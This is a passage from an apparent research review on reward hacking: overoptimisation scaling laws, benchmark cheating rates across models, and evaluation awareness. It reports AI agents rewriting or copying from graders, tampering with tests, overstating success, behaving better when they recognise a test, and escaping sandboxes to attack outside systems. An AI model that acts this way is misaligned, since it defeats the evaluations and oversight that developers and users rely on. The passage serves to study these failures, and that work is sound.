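For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert d into a number of samples. With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the peak to 1.25 and moves it to about 1,400 samples. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

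Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in the gold score comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. The optimizer's curse does not explain the fall by itself, because independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in the gold score without reversing it.

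The effect of compute depended on where the researchers spent it:

- More optimisation raised the gold score up to the peak and lowered it afterwards.
- A larger reward model gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly.
- A larger language model made little difference to the exploitation. One with 6 billion parameters started from a better score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

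The last result is evidence against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits a fixed grader harder, but it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating it, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the curves may not hold for models that are. The gold score also came from a network much like the proxies, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

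*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The curve fits these methods too, but so does a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

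Size doesn't guarantee a good grader either. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test in which eight public reward models chose between a good answer and one that exploited a known weakness. On average, they preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse in most categories than others with 3 and 8 billion. The models come from different developers and were trained differently, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that size helps when all else is equal.

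### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the reward model improved the gold score, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the learner sees M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the KL divergence from the starting model is at most K, the average improvement in true quality is at most

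$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that any given answer is a suitable reply to the current prompt.

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner has no information about the others. However much it optimises, it can't reliably find a better answer than the best one in those comparisons, and the best of 2M random draws exceeds the average by only a limited amount.

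With p = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and moving more than 7.6 nats from the starting model can't raise it. With a million comparisons, the limit is 5.4 standard deviations and the useful distance is 14.5 nats. Ten times as much data therefore increases the useful distance by only about 2.3 nats. If a developer increases optimisation without adding data, the extra optimisation will soon stop helping.

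Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They also prove that a learner can come within a constant factor of the limit if the comparisons are suitably chosen. Their theory explains why gains stop, but not why the gold score would fall.

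### Size can work in either direction

The language models in those experiments optimised a general measure of quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested a more specific incentive to give harmful answers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half the users wanted sound advice, and the other half were easy to please with harmful advice, such as encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin. A separate AI judge rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers measured how much more harmful the answers to the second group were.

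The effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited the vulnerable users less when acting as therapists, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They exploited them more when giving advice as general assistants (+0.81) and when discussing politics with users who liked to hear their own views (+0.72).

To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The correlation came close to the therapy setting's negative one only after they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models thus seem better both at acting on an explicit reason for caution and at noticing from someone's tone that flattery will work.

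In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models with pretraining but no safety training exploited vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size was not what protected these users. A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning did not predict its behaviour afterwards. Three of the chat models started with no measurable exploitation, and one of these ended up worse than the two smallest models in its family. The 11 models come from several developers, so the correlations do not separate the effect of size from other differences. The users were also simulated, which makes them a rough substitute for people.

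*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models from one family that differ mainly in size. Each model received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. One proxy reward, called outcome-only, checked little more than the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. Another, called answer-aware, also compared the answer with keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model judged which answers were reward hacking, and whether each was better or worse than the tested model's answer before reinforcement learning.

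| Parameters | Hacking, outcome-only reward | Hacking, answer-aware reward | Worse than before, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Hacking fell as model size increased under both rewards. Even in the best case, though, 11.9% of answers were hacks, and training had made about a quarter of answers worse. With the outcome-only reward, training made 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse.

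Adding a third check, for words describing the image, made results slightly worse at every size, because a model could mention objects without looking at them properly. On a separate set of chart questions, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a capable AI judge, rather than a keyword list, checked the evidence.

The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. Yao and colleagues tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. As model size rose from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67% to 46% with one algorithm and stayed at 67% to 68% with another.

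The effect of size may depend on whether the exploit takes skill. A model of any size can easily refuse everything, but answering correctly takes skill, so greater size mostly improves the honest alternative. Detecting from someone's style that they want flattery also takes skill, so in that case greater size improves the exploit. This explanation fits both sets of results and would account for the failure to find a single effect of size, but neither team tested it across both kinds of task.

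### When the learner never samples the honest strategy

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of older safety tests into text so that language models could play them. In one, Boat Race, an agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction and should complete laps of a track, but it can instead earn points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In another, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, but the true score always applies the penalty.

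They trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible score. Before training, all four did badly and there was no such gap between the visible and true scores. After training, the gap appeared at every size. In Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 visible points by going back and forth, but their true score was near zero.

In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 visible points and 25 true points. Two of the three runs at 7 billion reached about 25 visible points and 10 true points. The paper describes the gap as narrower at 14 billion, but in these rounded figures it is about 15 points at both sizes. Because of the cost, the largest model's runs in these two games stopped before training converged.

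In Boat Race, unlike in most of the other cases, the exploit isn't the best strategy even by the proxy's own standard. Completing laps would earn roughly 50 visible points, more than twice as much as the exploit. The models settle on the first behavior that earns points and never sample a full lap that training could reinforce. Better search could fix that. Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and finer-grained credit for single steps, but none of these solved the problem in the games where they tested them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut does earn more, so better search would only make the exploit more certain.

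The data a model sees before reinforcement learning can matter more than the model's size. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a puzzle, to combine given numbers to reach a target, along with the file that checks the solution. A model can solve the puzzle or rewrite the check. The proxy is whether the check passes, and arithmetic gives the exact true score.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating, before applying reinforcement learning again. Most of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to cheat heavily, and two cheated more than 96% of the time by the end. The smaller models' cheating rates mostly stayed below 20%.

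That apparent effect of size depended on how concentrated the examples of cheating were. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 solutions, 5% of which cheated. One of the models went on to cheat about 80% of the time, even though this set contained only about 100 examples of cheating, compared with nearly 190 in the larger set.

### Predicting when exploitation takes over

Training time is the easiest resource to vary, because a single run includes every shorter training time. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used 325 runs to study when exploitation takes over. They trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a known loophole. In the main set, a model could write its own test function and pass without solving the problem. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the sampled answers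 exploit the loophole.

A model that hacks more at the start often doesn't reach that point sooner. The timing also depends on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varies between runs with identical settings.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that leaves out the network altogether. For each problem, it keeps only the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else. At every step it draws answers from these probabilities and updates them in the form

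$$S_{t+1}\;\propto\;a(B_t)\odot S_t+b(B_t)$$

where S_t holds the probabilities for all the problems and B_t the answers just drawn. The factor a strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and b lets a rewarded hack on one problem make hacking likelier on others. (The working version applies this update to log odds.) The researchers fit a and b to a few real runs.

The simulator, trained only on ten runs of the small model, predicted the typical onset of hacking for eight recipes for training the larger model. Its median predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. The rank correlation between its predicted onsets and the actual ones was 0.85. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, presumably because hacking never took over before training ended. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 12.9%.

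This is encouraging for anyone who wants to forecast exploitation before paying for a large run, because the sudden drops in the traffic simulation seemed to make that very difficult. However, the simulator can predict when an exploit will spread only if someone has already labelled that exploit.

Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more answers per problem, up to 64 instead of 16, could make hacking start earlier in training. With more answers, a rare hack is more likely to appear and be rewarded. However, they measure onset in training steps, and a step with 64 answers per problem uses four times as many samples as one with 16. If hacking starts in half as many steps, it has still taken twice as many samples.

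The order of the problems had a large effect on when hacking began, without requiring more compute. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The researchers used the simulator to choose four better orders, which in real training delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones.

### Two models with the same pretraining

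All these experiments train models on tasks with a known flaw. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead measures how often already trained models use shortcuts in ordinary-looking work. An agent gets a folder of files and tools for running code, and has to clean data, search logs, speed up a program or rebuild missing records. In one log search, the intended method takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 noticed a grader file containing the answers and copied them in two calls. The benchmark counts this run as an exploit even though the output was correct.

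The benchmark includes two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero used them 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four kinds of task.

The stated sample sizes imply about 275 scored results per model, so V3's rate reflects only one or two exploits. V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% on individual task types are hard to interpret, because one exploit in about 70 results would already be 1.4%. The overall difference is still far too large to be chance.

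Comparing R1-Zero with V3 doesn't isolate the effect of compute. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also skipped the training on example answers, which may have taught V3 to work as users expect. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. R1-Zero also reasons at length before acting, so the models probably differ in running time as well. And comparing two models with different kinds of training reveals little about what happens as the amount of one kind increases. Testing that would require training copies of one model on the same tasks for different lengths of time and testing each copy. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational, and treats it as strong evidence about training pipelines dominated by reinforcement learning.

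The other 11 models in the benchmark fit the same pattern only loosely. OpenAI's exploit rates run from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest task completion rate, 88.5%, and no exploits, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited more (3.9%) than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 (none). These released models differ from one another in even more ways than the DeepSeek pair does.

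### Harder tasks and stronger environments

Thaman also changed the tasks and kept the models the same. The harder versions have larger files, misleading extra material, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard versions. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
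|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant by themselves, but a rise in all 13 is unlikely to be chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same tendency in text games, where its five models exploited more as the games got harder in most combinations of model and game. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced exploitation but didn't end it. Models that could remember earlier games tended to repeat an exploit once they had used it.

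The effect of more compute is harder to predict because task difficulty often changes too. A given task is easier for a more capable model, which should make solving it honestly more attractive. But developers also give more capable models harder tasks. If difficulty grows as fast as ability, solving tasks honestly never becomes easier relative to taking the shortcut.

Thaman also varied the length of a job by chaining tasks so that each needs the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests that the jump comes from losing this check, not from length alone.

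Thaman hardened the benchmark's environment by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code, tightening the checks on answer format and randomising intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. For most of the models, this reduction in exploits is larger than the rise from standard to harder tasks. It may not last, since Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler exploits. The program that counts exploits also uses fixed rules, so it might not count a new kind of shortcut in the hardened environment.

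## Comparing frontier models: do more capable systems exploit more?

People who ask whether AI systems exploit more as they improve usually have released models in mind, and testers have now measured dozens of them. Some testers find that more capable models exploit more, some find that they exploit less, and one government institute finds no clear trend. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of compute, because released models differ in size, training and safeguards all at once.

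### Frequency, sophistication and novelty

"Exploiting more" has at least three meanings. Frequency is the share of runs in which a model takes an unintended route to a good score. Sophistication is how much skill and how many steps that route requires. Novelty is whether the route lies outside the designers' model, so nobody had foreseen it.

Suppose model A exploits a test in 30 of 100 runs, each time by copying from an answer file that the testers knew was exposed. Model B exploits it in only 2 of 100, but both times it combines several small flaws in a way the testers had never considered. Model A exploits the test fifteen times as often, but model B's exploits give the testers more reason to suspect that they have missed others.

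A crude exploit can be novel too. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, describes how several versions of ChatGPT started mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model built to encourage a "nerdy" persona, which happened to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. The exploit took no skill, because a regularity in the proxy reward that the designers had not noticed was enough to produce it.

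Most published rates measure frequency and nothing else.

### Five models on the same hacking tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. The tasks require hacking, but only within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside those limits, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

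A language model screened the record of every run, and AISI checked this monitor against cases people had identified by hand. The monitor probably missed some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The fifth model, Claude Mythos Preview, tried to cheat in 7.8%, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

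AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability. It infers that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including the alignment training meant to make the model behave as they intend.

The numbers are consistent with this explanation, but they give little basis for ruling out a trend. Each rate has a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points, so the three OpenAI models are practically indistinguishable. Pooling the runs gives 12.7% for OpenAI's models and about 8.4% for Anthropic's, a difference that chance would rarely produce if the runs were independent. The data therefore provide some evidence that the developers differ, but with only five models, they provide very little evidence about capability.

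An earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, gives weak evidence that more capable models exploit more. In runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a published solution and one in which o3 had. It found none for the other models, most of which were older or weaker. However, four cases are very few, and the number of attempts varied between models.

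### Why stronger programmers have smaller gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found less exploitation in stronger models. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests that check each feature separately. A hidden set of tests combines the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test needs both in a single query. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

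$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

A program that fully meets the specification passes both sets, so its gap is zero.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. Even the strongest had some gap.

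The gap between visible and hidden test scores is weaker evidence about exploitation than it looks. When every model scores close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, which depends on programming ability. Better programmers will then have smaller gaps whether or not they exploit less. An agent that honestly builds every feature but fails to make them work together could score 98% on the visible tests and 60% on the hidden ones, a gap of 38 points. An agent that memorises a tenth of the visible tests and builds the rest well might have a gap of only 10 points.

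Some failures were clearly exploits. For example, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a stored table. But the gap includes both exploits and ordinary mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues don't separate the two in their comparison across models.

*SpecBench* also tested the effect of longer runs, which doesn't require comparing models. It gave the agents more rounds to revise their programs and tracked the gap at each round. Extra rounds did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The visible tests guided every revision, so an agent could keep improving its score by patching single features. This fits the argument that search under a flawed proxy can find better solutions and better exploits at the same time.

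### When exploits count as ability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026).

The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how the testers scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if they counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if they counted it as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

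Although the same model set a record on another set of tasks, it cheated about as often as its predecessors, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in the UK institute's hacking tests.

METR's scoring problem affects any attempt to plot exploitation against capability, because capability is usually measured by scores that exploits can raise. Suppose two models can each solve 40% of a benchmark honestly, but one also uses exploits to pass half of the remaining tasks. That model scores 70%, so a chart would show it as more capable and more prone to exploits, although the two have the same ability. Counting exploits as failures can create the opposite bias, because a model that uses an exploit on a task it could have solved honestly then looks weaker than it is.

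Cheating can inflate pass rates by a large margin. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Removing passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. For some models, the original rate was up to five times the corrected one.

In June 2026, the coding software company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. Rogero reports that the auditor judged 63% of the successful attempts to have retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The UK institute's rates are shares of all runs, not just successful ones, so they can't be compared directly with this figure.

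Cursor concluded that more capable models generally exploit more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions and can only be passed with an exploit, showed the same pattern except in Anthropic's Claude models. The exceptions come from different developers, which is hard to reconcile with a general effect of capability. Rogero also cites EvilGenie, a programming benchmark, as evidence that agents hard-code answers or tamper with tests, but infers no trend from it. Overall, Rogero considers the evidence on frequency mixed.

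### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest spread comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives each one's average cheating rate over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of the individual figures.

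| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models available have the lowest exploitation rates, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more exploitation on a fixed set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than the older Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model in the comparison cheated less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

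The seven best results all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, while four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Differences in what developers train their models to avoid could explain much of this gap, so these results don't establish that capability lowers the rate.

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The averages also don't show where the cheating occurs. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others averages 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A user could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second model.

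Gray Swan's test is also broad. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. That could be carelessness as much as exploitation, so a careless model might score badly without looking for loopholes.

### Getting stuck

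Part of the conflict between these results may come from task difficulty. Models seem to exploit more when they are stuck, as Thaman's comparison of standard and harder tasks suggests. If a model exploits only when it can't find an honest solution, then

$$P(\text{exploit}) = P(\text{stuck}) \times P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{stuck})$$

Suppose an older model gets stuck on 60% of tasks and exploits 20% of those, so it exploits 12% of all tasks. A newer model gets stuck on 20% and exploits half of those, so it exploits 10% of all tasks. The newer model looks slightly better on this benchmark even though it is two and a half times as likely to exploit when stuck. If its users give it harder work, on which it gets stuck 60% of the time, its overall rate rises to 30%.

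A fixed benchmark can therefore show falling rates as models improve, even if rates in actual use stay level or rise. *SpecBench* provides some evidence about the effect of harder jobs. For each tenfold increase in program size, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. However, program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and larger programs also leave more room for honest mistakes.

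The most useful comparison would report both factors in the formula, but testers can rarely observe when a model is stuck. They could estimate how often this happens by running the same model in a version of the environment without the known shortcuts. The share of tasks it fails there would roughly measure how often it needs a shortcut.

### Instructions and other agents

A tester's instructions can change a model's cheating rate by more than the difference between many pairs of models. In Kouremetis's experiment on 22 models, the models cheated in 33.0% of baseline runs. Adding a strict prompt, with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced that to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

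Four models cheated more when prompted not to. Each model ran only once per task and prompt, so a single run changes its rate by 4.3 percentage points, and some of these increases could be due to chance. Rogero reproduces an older METR test in which asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised the rate from 80% to 95%, while asking it not to reward hack lowered the rate to 70%.

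Other agents' behavior has a stronger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated.

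Agents also carried the habit over to new problems. When Vaid gave agents a fresh task with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. The same six models cheated at rates from 2% to 94%, depending on the experiment and on what the agents had seen. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

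A model's published exploitation rate is therefore a poor forecast of its behavior in deployment unless the test resembles the deployment. The same model could behave very differently when it works alone under strict instructions than when it shares a workspace with hundreds of other agents.

### Training against exploitation

Developers also read these results and can change the next model in response. Suppose more capable models would exploit more if developers did nothing, but developers train harder against exploitation whenever it becomes a nuisance. Exploitation rates across released models could then stay flat or fall, so such a trend would not show that capability has no effect on exploitation.

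Capability could therefore have a strong effect on exploitation even if the trend across released models is flat. To find that effect, researchers would have to compare versions of the models from before developers trained them against exploitation, and outsiders seldom have access to these.

The training may also fail to generalise. In an Anthropic experiment that Rogero describes, models that had learned to reward hack became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks. Tests that resemble the training data can therefore make a correction look more complete than it is.

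### Knowing that it is a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a misleadingly low cheating rate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares cheating rates in an environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

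This could distort a comparison. Suppose those two rates are how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it recognises a test (7%) and when it doesn't (34%). If it recognised none of the tests in a benchmark, it would cheat on 34% of them. If it recognised 90%, the measured rate would fall to about 10% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%). A developer could mistake that drop for progress even though the model behaved the same as before outside tests.

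There are good reasons for caution about this result. peralice calls it very tentative, chose the change to the prompt that seemed most telling, and tested it in one environment. The line may also work as a hint that shortcuts are unwelcome, which would lower the rate without the model having distinguished tests from real work. (Separating these explanations takes experiments on what a model believes about its grader.)

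In the same researcher's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although they tied at 4.1% in the comparison of 20 models. Fable 5.2's rate was near zero in most environments, but on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, it exploited the grader's flaws about as much as Opus 5.5 seemed to. peralice suspects that the main change was in the model's behaviour in recognisable traps.

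Anthropic's measurements also show rising awareness of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which investigators looked at the model's internal activity. They judged that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic's report gives almost no indication of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

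A model's comments about being tested are a poor substitute for such measurements, because a model that makes fewer of them may recognise tests less often or may just mention them less. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Yet METR observed substantial situational awareness in the same model.

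For this reason, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. It added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. This warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate. The result may reflect real improvement, but a low rate on tests that a model can recognise can't establish that.

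Evidence from ordinary use avoids part of the problem. Rogero cites an August 2026 study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real sessions with coding agents. Transluce found that the agents often overstated their success or weakened oversight, and it classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.

### Release dates and compute

Even a clean trend across successive models would be weak evidence about the effect of compute, since newer models aren't necessarily trained with more of it. Developers can also improve a model with better algorithms or training data.

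Plotting exploit rates against outside estimates of training compute would avoid this problem only if the estimates were accurate. If their errors differ between developers, the plot could show a false trend or hide a real one.

Total training compute would be a crude measure anyway, because pretraining and reinforcement learning may affect exploitation differently. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could come from either, from training against exploitation, or from better recognition of tests.

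### More elaborate exploits

The evidence for growing sophistication is less mixed. Rogero starts with early cases such as a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race, and a simulated claw that only appeared to grasp a ball. These systems found their tricks through trial and error, more or less by accident.

In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find a way to pass. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

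The boat could not have done anything similar, however well it searched, because it had no internet connection and no other boats to communicate with. Some of the increase in sophistication therefore comes from giving models more tools. Ability must also account for part of the increase, because a weaker model with the same access would probably have failed at many of the steps.

Reporting also favours dramatic cases. As developers run more agents, they are more likely to find rare exploits, so the most elaborate known exploit will tend to become more elaborate even if the models stay the same. A fairer comparison would test old and new models on the same tasks with the same tools, and count the steps in a typical exploit as well as in the most elaborate one.

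Exploits can become more sophisticated even as they become less frequent. When stricter prompts reduced cheating in the experiment on 22 models, the remaining cases shifted from looking up solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. More sophisticated exploits may also be harder to detect. If two models each exploit 20% of tasks, but the monitor catches 90% of one model's exploits and 50% of the other's, the measured rates are 18% and 10%. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant, because the exploits may become harder to detect and more damaging.

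### Exploits that nobody foresaw

None of these comparisons measures novelty, which is the measure closest to the question of whether learners use strategies outside their designers' model. Testers have already foreseen any shortcut they plant in an environment, so a model that takes it 100% of the time still shows no novelty.

Designs with hidden tests do better here. *SpecBench* can register an exploit that no one had imagined if it makes a hidden test fail, but it also registers honest mistakes. Reading complete records of runs can also reveal surprises, but a monitor tuned on known examples will probably recognise similar ones most easily.

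A configuration error made one of UK AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation system. This set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI strengthened its security afterwards. The testers had never meant to measure behaviour on an impossible task, so no planned scenario would have captured this.

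Unforeseen exploits don't require a frontier model. Rogero describes a 2018 study of networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest scans. The networks learned to identify the hospital, which their designers had not wanted, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. They did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. These networks were small, were trained without reinforcement learning, and could not plan.

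Testers could measure novelty directly by listing every shortcut they can think of before a run, then having someone else check which of the exploits that occur are missing from the list. The share of exploits missing from the list also depends on the testers' imagination, so comparing two models would require using the same list for both. If testers added the first model's exploits to the list, those exploits would count as foreseen when the second model used them.

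## Telling an accidental exploit from one based on a model of the grader

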